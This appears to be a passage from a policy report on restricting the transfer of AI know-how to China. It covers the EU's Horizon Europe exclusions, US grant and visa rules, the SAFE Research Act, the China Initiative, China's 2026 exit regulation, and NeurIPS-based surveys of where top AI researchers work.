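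A foreign company can also set up a new subsidiary instead of buying an existing business. For example, a Chinese developer could open a laboratory in Munich and recruit engineers from German AI companies. The EU law doesn't require prior approval for such projects, known as greenfield investments. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* notes that member states may still screen them. CFIUS generally can't review them because there is no American business to buy, although it can object to a site near a military base.

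Some deals that the rules cover go unreported. CFIUS identified thousands of possible cases in 2025, looked closely at 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Screening also begins late in a negotiation, when the buyer may already have spent weeks studying the target's technology and interviewing its engineers. A seller can withhold its training recipes until officials approve the deal, but a start-up that is running out of money may not feel able to refuse a buyer who asks for them sooner.

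The hardest gap to close is the hiring of whole teams. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, including two of its three founders, and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. This gave Microsoft much of what it would have gained by buying the company. CFIUS had no role because both companies were American, but a foreign company could try the same thing. Britain's competition regulator decided that the arrangement counted as a merger and then cleared it, so officials can sometimes treat a team and a licence together as a business. That would be much harder if the engineers resigned one by one and joined the same foreign employer.

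## Closing research programmes to Chinese institutions

The European Union has closed most of Horizon Europe, its main research fund, to institutions in China, including nearly all the fund's joint projects to develop AI. The United States has no ban that broad. Its funding agencies mostly make researchers disclose their foreign ties and then judge each project, and in December 2025 Congress dropped a proposal, the SAFE Research Act, that would have gone much further. Both systems limit who can take part in publicly funded research, but neither makes it illegal to write a paper with a Chinese colleague.

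### What Horizon Europe now excludes

Horizon Europe has a budget of €93.5 billion for 2021 to 2027, and much of it pays for projects that institutions in several countries run together. Most of these projects are either research and innovation actions, which look for new knowledge or test whether an idea could work, or innovation actions, which build prototypes and prepare products for the market. The European Commission barred Chinese organisations from innovation actions in 2023. Since 2026 it has also barred them from most research and innovation actions, according to Science|Business' *Here’s how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year* (2026).

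The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* lists the research topics that remain open, which include democracy, cultural heritage, climate science, food and biodiversity. Health, civil security, digital technology, industry and space are closed, as is most research on energy and transport.

| Type of project | Most Chinese universities | Universities under China's industry ministry | EU companies controlled from China |
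|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation actions | Closed | Closed | Closed in critical technologies, including AI, where the call says so |
| Research on digital technology, health, security, industry or space | Closed | Closed | Open unless the call says otherwise |
| Research on the listed topics, such as climate science | Open | Closed | Open unless the call says otherwise |
| Networking and support projects | Usually open to unfunded partners | Closed | Open unless the call says otherwise |

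Suppose universities in Leuven, Turin and Shenzhen want to find a cheaper way to train language models. They cannot do it as a Horizon research action unless the Shenzhen university drops out or the Commission grants an exception. If they instead apply under climate science to use AI to predict droughts, the Shenzhen university can probably stay.

The strictest rule applies to universities run or supervised by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees much of the country's defence industry. They cannot join any project in the work programme, whatever its subject. Among them are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to weapons research that includes Beihang University in Beijing. But not every university with military links falls under the ministry. China's armed forces run the National University of Defense Technology,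 so on a literal reading this rule does not cover it, and only the general ban on Chinese institutions applies.

Another rule can exclude Chinese-owned companies in Europe from some EU projects. Midea's German subsidiary Kuka, for example, could be kept out of a project to test new factory robots. It could still join one doing earlier-stage research, unless the call for proposals had its own restrictions.

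These changes affect a small part of the fund. Chinese institutions were taking part in about 107 projects in late 2025, according to *The EU realpolitik turn in research cooperation with China* (2025), by the Slovak think tank CEIAS. Horizon Europe had funded more than 15,000 by then. Most collaboration between European and Chinese scientists happens outside the programme, under national grants, company contracts or no special funding, and the new rules do not apply to it.

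### Partners who pay their own way

An institution that cannot get EU money can often join a Horizon project as an "associated partner", which does part of the work at its own expense. Chinese institutions have mostly done this since China lost its automatic right to EU research funding in 2014. Under the latest change, a Chinese laboratory may not take part in the closed areas in any capacity, including as an unpaid partner, a subcontractor or a contributor of equipment. The Next Web's *The EU's strategic rebalancing of research partnerships with China* (2026) understates this change by describing it as a loss of automatic eligibility for EU funding.

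Chinese institutions can therefore still join as unfunded partners, mainly in the listed research topics and in projects that organise networks or conferences. The ban on research and innovation actions does not cover exchange schemes for researchers, which are a different type of project, but the ban on the industry ministry's universities does. The Commission can also make exceptions case by case "for justified reasons".

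The ban applies to institutions, not nationalities, so a Chinese citizen employed by Delft University of Technology can work on a closed AI project as part of Delft's team. The American deemed-export rule, by contrast, depends on the engineer's citizenship. The ban is much easier for universities to apply, but it does nothing about the know-how a researcher might later take to a job in China.

### The Commission's reasons

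The Commission gives two main reasons in the work programme. The first is that China has not offered European researchers and companies fair terms. The two sides have been negotiating a "joint roadmap" for scientific cooperation since 2019, and the Commission complains of a persistent lack of progress. The second is that Chinese policy encourages the "undesired transfer" of European intellectual property. The Commission cites several laws and strategies, including military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian economy and its armed forces. Horizon projects must have exclusively civil aims, which is hard to guarantee if a partner also works on missiles.

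The military argument justifies excluding the industry ministry's universities fairly well. The argument about fair terms is a weaker reason to close early-stage research to everyone else. By the Commission's own account, the talks made progress on research and stalled mainly on innovation, meaning the steps that turn results into products. That would support the 2023 ban on innovation actions better than the 2026 ban. It would be reasonable to think that the distinction between research and product development no longer matters much in fields like AI, where a new training method can be in a commercial model within months. The Commission may have decided this, but it did not give it as a reason.

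### From recommendation to law

Outside Horizon Europe, the EU has mostly given advice. In May 2024 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a recommendation on research security, the rules and checks meant to stop unwanted transfer of knowledge through academic work. According to the European Commission's *Research Security*, it asks governments to write national policies, funders to build in safeguards, and universities to assess the risks of their foreign partnerships. The recommendation is not binding and does not single out China.

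In February 2026 the Commission published a survey of what each country had done. It is also developing an online platform to help universities check potential partners. Many need this help, because a small physics department is unlikely to be able to trace who funds a laboratory in Harbin. At a Commission-backed event in November 2026, Mirko van Muijen, a Commission official, described openness and security as compatible aims. Garrison (2026), in *From policy to practice*, notes that the recommendation leaves much of the responsibility with research organisations. Universities also have to consider the income and publications they would lose by turning down a partner.

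In October 2025 Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, said that research security would become part of the planned European Research Area Act, according to ZSI, an Austrian research institute. Mugur (2026) reports in *Comisia Europeană propune Actul privind Spațiul European de Cercetare (ERA Act)* that the Commission adopted its proposal for the act on 2 December 2026. The act is meant to let researchers, knowledge and technology move freely within the EU.

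Early accounts of the proposal focus on other matters. EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026), from an alliance of life-science institutes, mentions protection for scientific freedom, a shared strategic agenda and national research plans, but not research security. This is weak evidence that the promised provisions were dropped, because a short statement from an interest group will focus on what its members care about. The European Parliament and the Council can also add or remove provisions during negotiations. Until both agree on a text, the 2024 recommendation remains voluntary.

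The proposal's protections for scientists could also limit the restrictions governments can impose. Researchers would be free to choose their own questions, and authorities could not make them seek political approval. But Maassen and Palmowski (2026) write in *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom* that the freedom to decide how and when to publish is subject to "lawfully agreed" arrangements with funders. A funder could presumably still set security conditions if the researcher accepted them with the grant.

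### How grants reach research that export law exempts

A funding agency can influence even the open research that American export law exempts, because nobody is entitled to a grant. The agency can ask who else pays the applicant and refuse the application based on the answer. A professor in Boston might therefore lose federal funding for writing an open paper with a colleague at a Chinese university on the Entity List, even though the collaboration is lawful.

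The main American rules on disclosure come from NSPM-33, a memorandum President Trump signed in January 2021. It told agencies to collect standard information from applicants about their jobs, funding and affiliations abroad, including any part in a foreign government's talent programme. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run a research security programme, with training and checks on foreign travel. Reporting a foreign post, such as a visiting professorship in Shanghai, does not by itself disqualify an applicant, but hiding one can lead to loss of the grant or prosecution.

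The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bans members of a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from working on federal research awards. Such programmes are linked to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia and typically have terms such as requiring members to pass on intellectual property or conceal their membership. The ban does not cover ordinary activities such as publishing together or speaking at a conference.

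The Defense Department has gone further. It keeps a list of foreign institutions it considers a risk, and Congress has restricted the use of the department's money for fundamental research with them. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 extended that restriction, according to the Association of American Universities' summary, *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*. The National Science Foundation plans to bar the use of its grants with flagged foreign entities, which would apply a similar restriction to civilian science.

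### The SAFE Research Act

The SAFE Research Act would have replaced much of this case-by-case judgement with a ban covering every federal research agency. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, offered it as an amendment to the 2026 defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Moolenaar, 2025) would have barred agencies from funding researchers who were affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" or who collaborated with anyone who was. The University of Washington (2025) warned that the bill looked back five years and counted activities such as conference participation and study-abroad programmes as collaboration.

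Universities worried most about the bill's five-year look-back. An American cancer researcher who wrote a paper in 2023 with someone at a Chinese university covered by the bill could be ineligible for a new grant in 2026, even if the work was legal, the researcher disclosed it, and the funding agency had no objection. Ending the collaboration would not help until the five years had passed.

In September 2025, the House passed the defence bill with the act in it. The next month, two university associations asked for the act to be removed. According to AIP, they wrote that the Pentagon's existing reviews let Americans work with foreign groups in fields where China is "already leapfrogging the United States". They also said that agencies were losing many of the staff who handle research security, which would have made a complicated new rule harder to apply. More than 750 scholars signed a separate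 letter, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025).

The Senate's version of the defence bill never included the act, and negotiators left it out of the final text. Trump signed the bill on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The proposal can easily return, since Congress writes a new defence bill every year and this version won a majority in the House.

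### How much research involves China's military institutions

Several groups have counted papers that Western scientists wrote with colleagues at Chinese military or defence institutions. In 2022 the Dutch outlet Follow the Money and ten other European newsrooms searched about 350,000 papers with European and Chinese authors, going back to 2000. They found that nearly 3,000, less than one per cent, were written with institutions tied to the Chinese military, most of them with the National University of Defense Technology. The share would be larger if they had counted every civilian university that does defence work, such as the Seven Sons.

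In September 2025 the House Select Committee reported a higher proportion in a narrower group, about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese co-authors or partners. More than half involved organisations connected to China's defence research and industry. The committee published this days before the House voted on its chairman's SAFE Research Act, so it had a reason to present such collaboration as a problem. The Pentagon's money may also have paid for only one American's share of the work, because scientists often acknowledge every grant that supported any co-author.

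Much of the research collaboration that governments worry about is in AI. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2023 found that American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. The number had roughly quadrupled since 2010, though growth had nearly stopped by 2021. These totals cover all Chinese institutions, and most of the papers have no known military connection.

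The number of joint papers doesn't measure what China's armed forces gained from them. Anyone can read a published paper, including a Chinese military officer. Partners in a joint project also share unpublished code, failed experiments and the tacit skill that comes from solving problems together, but nobody has measured how much of that reaches a weapons programme. The Corson study's finding that open science leaked little to the Soviet Union is less reassuring about China than it looks, because few Soviet scientists worked in American laboratories.

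According to CEIAS, RWTH Aachen University in Germany and Delft University of Technology worked with Chinese institutions close to the defence sector on technology with possible military uses. In April 2024 German police arrested three people accused of passing military technology to China. Prosecutors alleged that two of them had used their company to arrange for a German university to study engine parts that could be useful in warships. The university apparently thought it was dealing with an ordinary client. A ban on Chinese partners in Horizon Europe would not have stopped the study, because it was done under a private contract with a German company.

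### The China Initiative

The United States has tried using criminal law against researchers with undisclosed Chinese ties. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage. Over time, prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants from the agencies that funded them, usually without accusing them of stealing anything.

In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* published a database of the 77 cases it could identify. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law later used against Linwei Ding. Of the roughly 150 defendants, nearly nine in ten were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because some cases were unfinished and some defendants lived in China, where American courts could not reach them.

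The cases against academics went especially badly for prosecutors. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a jury failed to reach a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT a year after arresting him, because they learned that he had not been required to disclose the ties in question. They did convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme and failing to report income from it. The initiative's strongest results came from conventional spying cases, such as the conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain jet-engine secrets.

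The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had seen no sign that prejudice had driven its decisions, but accepted that it had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China. Many scientists had lost their careers without a trial. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, had separately questioned universities about 246 scientists, most of them Asian. By 2023, 103 of the 246 had lost their jobs, *Science* reported.

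In 2023, Xie and colleagues published a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 45 per cent of those who had won federal grants said they now wanted to avoid applying for them. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which later campaigned against the SAFE Research Act, ran the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer it. Even if the true figures were half as large, the initiative would have discouraged many more scientists than were charged under it.

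The failed prosecutions also strengthen the argument for clear disclosure rules. Several of the academics had filled in forms that differed between agencies and could leave an honest person unsure what to report. NSPM-33's standard forms reduce that doubt, which protects researchers and gives agencies better information.

### What the restrictions cost in research

The best studies of the harm to research compare scientists who were more exposed to the pressure with those who were less exposed. Jia, Roberts and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared those who had worked with colleagues in China before the NIH investigations began in 2018 with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, and the gap was wider when the researchers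 took citations into account. The pandemic may explain some of the decline, since China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries, but the decline began before the pandemic.

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues avoided that problem by ending their main comparison in 2019. They estimated that rising tension with China had reduced the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by two to six per cent. They found no similar fall in average productivity among scientists in China. Chinese researchers also began citing American work less, while Americans cited Chinese work as much as before.

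A loss of two to six per cent is modest for one scientist, but it adds up because scientists of Chinese descent make up a large share of American AI researchers. But the studies measure the effect of investigations and general hostility, and the Horizon exclusions involve neither. A Dutch professor may have to drop a partner from a grant application but does not have to fear arrest. The European rules should therefore do less harm to each researcher than the American campaign did, though nobody has yet measured their effect.

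The most relevant study for AI is by AlShebli and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed about five million papers. They matched papers that American and Chinese researchers wrote together with similar papers that each country produced without the other, and found that the joint papers had more impact. Some of that difference may arise because good scientists attract foreign partners more easily, which matching cannot fully correct for. The study also does not show which country gained more.

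### What Europe loses by closing the door

The main argument for openness is that foreign researchers can now learn a great deal from China. According to figures cited by CEIAS, China spends $723 billion on research, almost as much as the United States ($783 billion) and far more than Europe (roughly $410 billion). The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank often critical of Beijing, found that China led in 57 of 64 important technologies between 2019 and 2023, measured by its share of the most-cited papers. Chinese scientists cite one another unusually often, which inflates that measure, but hardly enough to explain such a large lead.

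When Western countries were far ahead, joint projects mostly carried knowledge to China. Now a European AI group that gives up a Chinese partner may lose as much knowledge as it protects. The loss can be easy to see in medicine. BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) describes a study, which the SAFE Research Act would have barred, in which American government scientists and Chinese universities searched data from 8,575 tumours for new cancer drug targets.

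Supporters of the restrictions can reply that Europeans do not need a joint grant to learn from China, because Europeans can read Chinese papers and download Chinese open-weight models, many of which come with detailed technical reports. Flynn and colleagues found that Americans kept citing Chinese work, which supports this argument. Using published work also carries less risk, because it does not bring Chinese engineers into European laboratories.

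This reply works well for what Chinese researchers write down, but much less well for tacit skill, which is what governments fear losing through joint projects. If Chinese engineers learn things from working alongside Europeans that they could not get from a paper, Europeans must learn such things from them too. European AI groups are mostly behind, so they have more to gain from this than American groups do. If the programmes closed, they would also lose a way of finding out what Chinese laboratories can do before the results are published.

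The exchange would still be bad for Europe where the partner works for China's armed forces, because training better AI researchers cannot make up for the military harm. That is a reason to exclude the industry ministry's universities and the National University of Defense Technology, but not to treat every other Chinese university the same way in every digital project. However, a narrower rule would require the Commission to judge each partner, and the people best able to do so are often the European scientists who want the collaboration.

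## Limits on the movement of AI researchers

Since 15 September 2026, Chinese authorities have had explicit power to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that may endanger China's technological security. Officials also reportedly make some leading AI staff ask permission before any trip abroad, which the published rules do not require. The United States and European governments mostly control entry instead, by refusing visas or vetting foreign students and researchers. The available surveys suggest that the United States loses more expertise than it protects by keeping Chinese researchers out, although a few who trained there and returned to China have built strong competitors.

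### What China's exit rules say

Premier Li Qiang signed the new regulation, State Council Order No. 841, in July. Most of its 19 articles deal mainly with travel safety warnings, false visa applications and the agencies that arrange people's documents, and have little to do with technology.

Article 4 of the text published by China's State Council (2026) is the most relevant to AI. It allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has violated export controls, technology-trade rules or similar regulations in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". Officials do not have to show that any harm resulted. The article sets no limit on the length of this ban, though it sets limits of six months to three years on exit bans for document fraud and for endangering national security while abroad.

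If an engineer from Hangzhou explains a restricted training method to a possible employer in Singapore and then flies home, officials could bar the engineer from leaving China again indefinitely. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who advise companies on the order, tell them to check whether a conversation or remote access to a system could count as a transfer. They also recommend a careful review before a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. China's draft export catalogue would add 23 AI technologies, so many more engineers could soon break the rules by discussing their work.

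Some press accounts describe the regulation inaccurately. Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, writes that it specifically targets people who work in batteries, rare earths and AI, but Article 4 names no industry. Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) criticizes Reuters for calling it a ban on anyone "deemed a potential threat", and quotes an unnamed professor who points out that there must also be a violation. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in the matter, but the regulation's text supports it on this point. Song and Guan agree that under Article 4 a person's job or employer is not enough for a ban.

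The requirement of a violation may protect people less than it seems to. A law in force since 2013 lets government departments stop citizens who might endanger national security and interests from leaving, even if they have broken no rule, and the new regulation does not remove that power. The regulation does require officials to tell people in writing why they cannot leave and how to challenge the decision, except where this could affect national security. A case about AI secrets could easily fall within that exception.

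Beijing was able to act without Article 4. According to Prior, it barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during the dispute over the company's sale to Meta, months before the regulation took effect.

### The travel approvals that officials have not published

On 26 May Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at private companies to get approval before travelling abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) names Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples. China had long restricted travel by senior staff of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields, and the reported change extended these restrictions to private firms. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026).

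In late September, Bloomberg reported that some founders and executives in AI and chips now also needed approval for their spouses and children to travel, even for short trips. Its sources expected the list of restricted people to grow. They did not describe a complete ban on travel, and it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone already on the list.

An executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company said that staff with access to secrets had faced travel restrictions for years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong, but that their families could still travel and their children could study abroad. The interview appears in the Sing Tao (星島日報) article *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026).

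| | Published regulation | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Any Chinese citizen who breaks the relevant rules | Selected founders, executives and researchers, and some of their families |
| Reason | A violation that may endanger security | The importance of the person's work |
| Effect | A ban on leaving | A need for approval before each trip |
| How people find out | Written notice, with exceptions | Private instructions from officials or employers |

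The reported practice restricts people because of their jobs, which Song and Guan say Article 4 does not allow. But the practice may not depend on Article 4. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes companies asking top engineers to hand over their passports. An engineer whose employer holds their passport cannot fly to a conference abroad, even if no ministry has issued a ban and border officers have no record of the engineer, and there is no formal decision to challenge.

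These claims rely largely on anonymous sources. The evidence that private AI companies restrict their staff's travel is fairly good, because several outlets have reported it and an affected executive has described something similar. The evidence about families is weaker.

### Why democracies mostly act at the point of entry

Governments have much more legal freedom to keep foreigners out than to keep their own citizens in. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone may leave any country, subject to limits for reasons such as national security, but nobody has a general right to enter a foreign one. The United States and the European states are parties to the covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

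The US State Department can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security, as Global Times points out. But there is no sign that the US government requires engineers at Google or OpenAI to get permission for personal trips abroad, and an American who wants to work for a Chinese company usually needs a licence only if the work itself is controlled.

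One weakness of entry controls is that they screen people before they have learned much. A student who has just finished a degree in Harbin has little American know-how to take home, but a researcher who has spent six years at a leading laboratory has a great deal. By then the researcher often has a green card, so the government can neither refuse entry nor use the deemed-export rule.

### American visas for students and workers

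The main American security measure is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an institution that supports military-civil fusion. Undergraduates and green-card holders are exempt.

The State Department does not publish a list of these institutions. Universities assume it includes the Seven Sons of National Defence, but applicants can be sure their institution is on it only when a consular officer refuses them a visa. The rule depends more on where people studied than on what they plan to do. It could bar a Beihang graduate from a doctorate in machine translation but allow a graduate of a university with no known military ties to come and work on drone navigation.

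By September 2020 the department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, and it refused nearly 2,000 applicants in fiscal year 2021. The Georgetown centre that Toner now runs had estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year in science, engineering and related fields. President Biden left the rule in place.

Policy on other Chinese students has changed more than once. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. Two weeks later, after trade talks with Beijing, Trump said Chinese students were welcome. In August he spoke of admitting 600,000, more than twice the number then enrolled. A student deciding where to spend five years on a doctorate could reasonably have worried that the policy would change again.

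In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for twelve months, on many new H-1B visas, the usual work visa for skilled foreigners. The stated aim was to stop companies from replacing Americans with cheaper foreign workers, not to protect technology, but the fee affects many of the same people as technology controls do. The government later explained that the fee did not apply to people already in the country who switched from a student visa. A Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Stanford could therefore take a job at Nvidia without the fee, but Nvidia would have to pay it to hire the same person from a laboratory in Toronto.

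The fee matters much less to a large AI company, which may pay a top researcher millions of dollars, than to a university. It can exceed a young postdoctoral researcher's annual salary. The fee is therefore most likely to keep out people at the start of their careers, before anyone knows which of them will be exceptional.

### Vetting in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain checks people individually. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which the Foreign Office has run since 2007, many foreigners need a security certificate before they can get a visa for postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects, including computer science and AI. Citizens of EU countries, the United States, Japan and several other friendly states are exempt, so a Chinese or Indian applicant for a doctorate in machine learning needs a certificate but a French applicant does not.

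Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme was originally meant to stop the spread of knowledge useful for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Britain added advanced conventional military technology in 2020 and extended the checks to researchers as well as students in 2021. Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures *The Guardian* published in 2023. Much of that increase probably came from the wider scope. The figures don't show the refusal rate or how many of the refused applicants worked on AI.

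An ATAS check is more precise than the American proclamation because officials consider the person's proposed research as well as their background. It is slower, though, and it works only if officials understand the research. A project on coordinating groups of robots could be useful in warehouses, drone attacks or both, and the applicant may not know which when applying.

The Dutch government put a bill for a broader scheme out for consultation in 2025. It would require screening for people who want access to sensitive technology at universities and research institutes, and officials expected about 8,000 checks a year. The draft tied screening to the technology instead of the person's nationality. This means more checks, but it avoids the legal problem with an earlier Dutch policy. In 2012 the country's supreme court ruled that special restrictions on Iranians in nuclear-related studies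 were discriminatory.

Dutch universities objected that the checks proposed in the bill would slow recruitment and make the Netherlands less attractive to foreign researchers. The bill has not yet become law, so no one has been refused under it. Universities can already turn applicants away, but they do not have access to intelligence files.

### What the ratio of 30 to 1 measures

In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had "made the opposite journey". The Straits Times ran the article as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The figure comes from a study by Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*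 (2026), they recorded where each researcher with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had studied and now worked.

The ratio therefore compares the sizes of two groups at one point in time, with the larger group in the United States, rather than how many people moved each way in 2025. The smaller group is most likely researchers from the United States who work in China, since the article is about China's difficulty in recruiting foreigners. IANS describes a move "from the United States to China", which could also mean Chinese researchers going home, but that reading is hard to reconcile with an earlier survey, in which about one Chinese researcher had gone home for every nine who stayed in the United States.

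The same study found that China now employs more top AI researchers than the United States does, even though the 30-to-1 ratio seems to favor the United States. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the shares for 2022 and 2025. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the results of two earlier surveys that also used NeurIPS papers, both by the Paulson Institute, a Chicago think tank.

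| NeurIPS authors | Working in the US | Working in China | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 42% | 28% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022, Carnegie China's figures | 46.4% | 27.1% | The Information |
| 2025 | 34.2% | 40.6% | The Information |

The two sets of figures for 2022 differ by up to four points, presumably because the studies chose or classified authors differently. This difference is small compared with the change since 2019.

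China gained mainly by keeping its own researchers. The Economist tracked NeurIPS authors and found that, among those with a first degree from China, the share who had stayed there rose from about a third in 2019 to 58 per cent in 2022 and 68 per cent in 2025. IANS reports that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States also rose. This probably means that they make up a larger share of researchers in the United States, since a smaller fraction of China's graduates now leaves.

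*China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ma described both a push and a pull. The pull includes the industry that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built. The surveys cannot separate the effect of that industry from the effect of American visa policy. They also may not yet reflect the most recent restrictions, because many attendees of the 2025 conference had decided where to study years before.

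Papers at the NeurIPS conference are an imperfect guide to who can build a frontier model. American companies now keep much of their best work secret, so their researchers may publish less than their skill would suggest. Chinese developers have been more open. Surveys based on NeurIPS papers may therefore exaggerate China's lead among the people whose know-how governments most want to protect.

### The researchers who stayed and those who went home

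When a country refuses entry to a foreign researcher, it protects the know-how that person would have learned there and taken home. It also loses the work the person would have done, which a competitor may get instead. Which effect is larger depends heavily on how many of the researchers it refuses would have stayed.

Sheehan and Zhuang provide the best evidence on whether AI researchers of Chinese origin stay in the United States. They followed up on 100 who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still in training.

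A policy of general exclusion looks very bad on these numbers. If the United States had excluded all 100, it would have kept ten people who later went to China from gaining American experience, but it would also have lost the 87 who stayed. Some of the 87 would probably have gone to Canada or Europe, but others would have gone to work for Alibaba or Tencent.

The sample is small, though, and everyone in it had reached the United States by 2019, so it does not show whether students arriving now will stay as often. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that about 30 per cent of the AI researchers around them were going back to China. If that one person's impression is accurate, the rate of return is much higher than Sheehan and Zhuang found, although more than twice as many researchers are staying as leaving.

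The argument for exclusion is stronger if a few researchers matter far more than the rest. One of the ten returnees was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded Moonshot. Yao Shunyu, a researcher at OpenAI, later became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Excluding either of them from the United States might have slowed a Chinese competitor more than losing several ordinary researchers would have hurt an American company.

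But a visa officer would have had to identify them while they were still students. Both earned their first degrees at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which is not one of the Seven Sons, so the 2020 proclamation would probably have let them in had it existed when they applied. A rule broad enough to exclude them would also have excluded many of the people who stayed.

China also appears able to produce strong AI researchers without American training. The Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford, studied the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that over half had never worked or studied outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned. This second finding is weak evidence that US-trained researchers generally return, because the sample includes those who went back to work for DeepSeek but misses those who stayed at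 companies such as Google.

Simon (2026) argues that talent gives a country an advantage only when its institutions can turn skills into knowledge and products. Chinese researchers excluded from other countries had few chances to do frontier work at home ten years ago, but they could now join DeepSeek or Moonshot. Excluding them therefore helps China more than it used to.

The best-known historical case, that of Qian Xuesen, went badly for the United States. Qian, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 after officials accused him of being a communist. The government then kept him from leaving the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 it let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's missiles. One case proves little about AI, but this one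 shows that an expert can still offer a great deal after five years away from secret work.

None of these studies follows the students and researchers whom governments turned away. The refusals under the 2020 proclamation would look sensible if most of those refused had later joined Chinese weapons programmes, but if most had gone into ordinary AI companies, the United States would have lost useful people for little benefit. As with research funding, a narrow rule on military-linked universities is still easier to defend than a broad one.

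### What exit controls may cost China

China's exit controls keep skill in the country, but they also reduce what Chinese researchers can learn abroad. Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that "what stops moving is the tacit layer". Li expected famous researchers to keep finding ways to travel, while students and mid-career engineers moved less. The reported Chinese restrictions affect famous researchers first, so in China both groups may stay home.

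The problem China is trying to solve may also be fairly small, since more of its researchers were choosing to stay even before the reported approvals began. Like the Manus order, the controls could make some people leave sooner. Bloomberg suggested that researchers with international ambitions may now have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or go abroad, before they become important enough for officials to restrict.

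Travel restrictions may also hurt China's recruitment of scientists. China has introduced a new visa for scientists and offers generous research grants. It especially wants to attract Chinese researchers who have worked in American laboratories, but they are also the people most likely to be put on a restricted list once they return. A Chinese researcher at Google with an offer from Tencent now has to consider whether, after moving home, they and their children would need permission to visit friends in California.

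## Why Washington has been more cautious than its European partners

American officials plan for a possible war with China over Taiwan, and they assume that AI know-how reaching a Chinese company may also reach China's armed forces. Most European governments don't expect to fight in Asia. They sell a great deal to China, and they worry about both Chinese power and dependence on American technology. Washington has therefore usually restricted transfers to China earlier and more broadly. This has been less true since 2025, because the Trump administration has approved sales of advanced chips to China while the EU has closed most of its research fund to Chinese institutions.

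### The American security case

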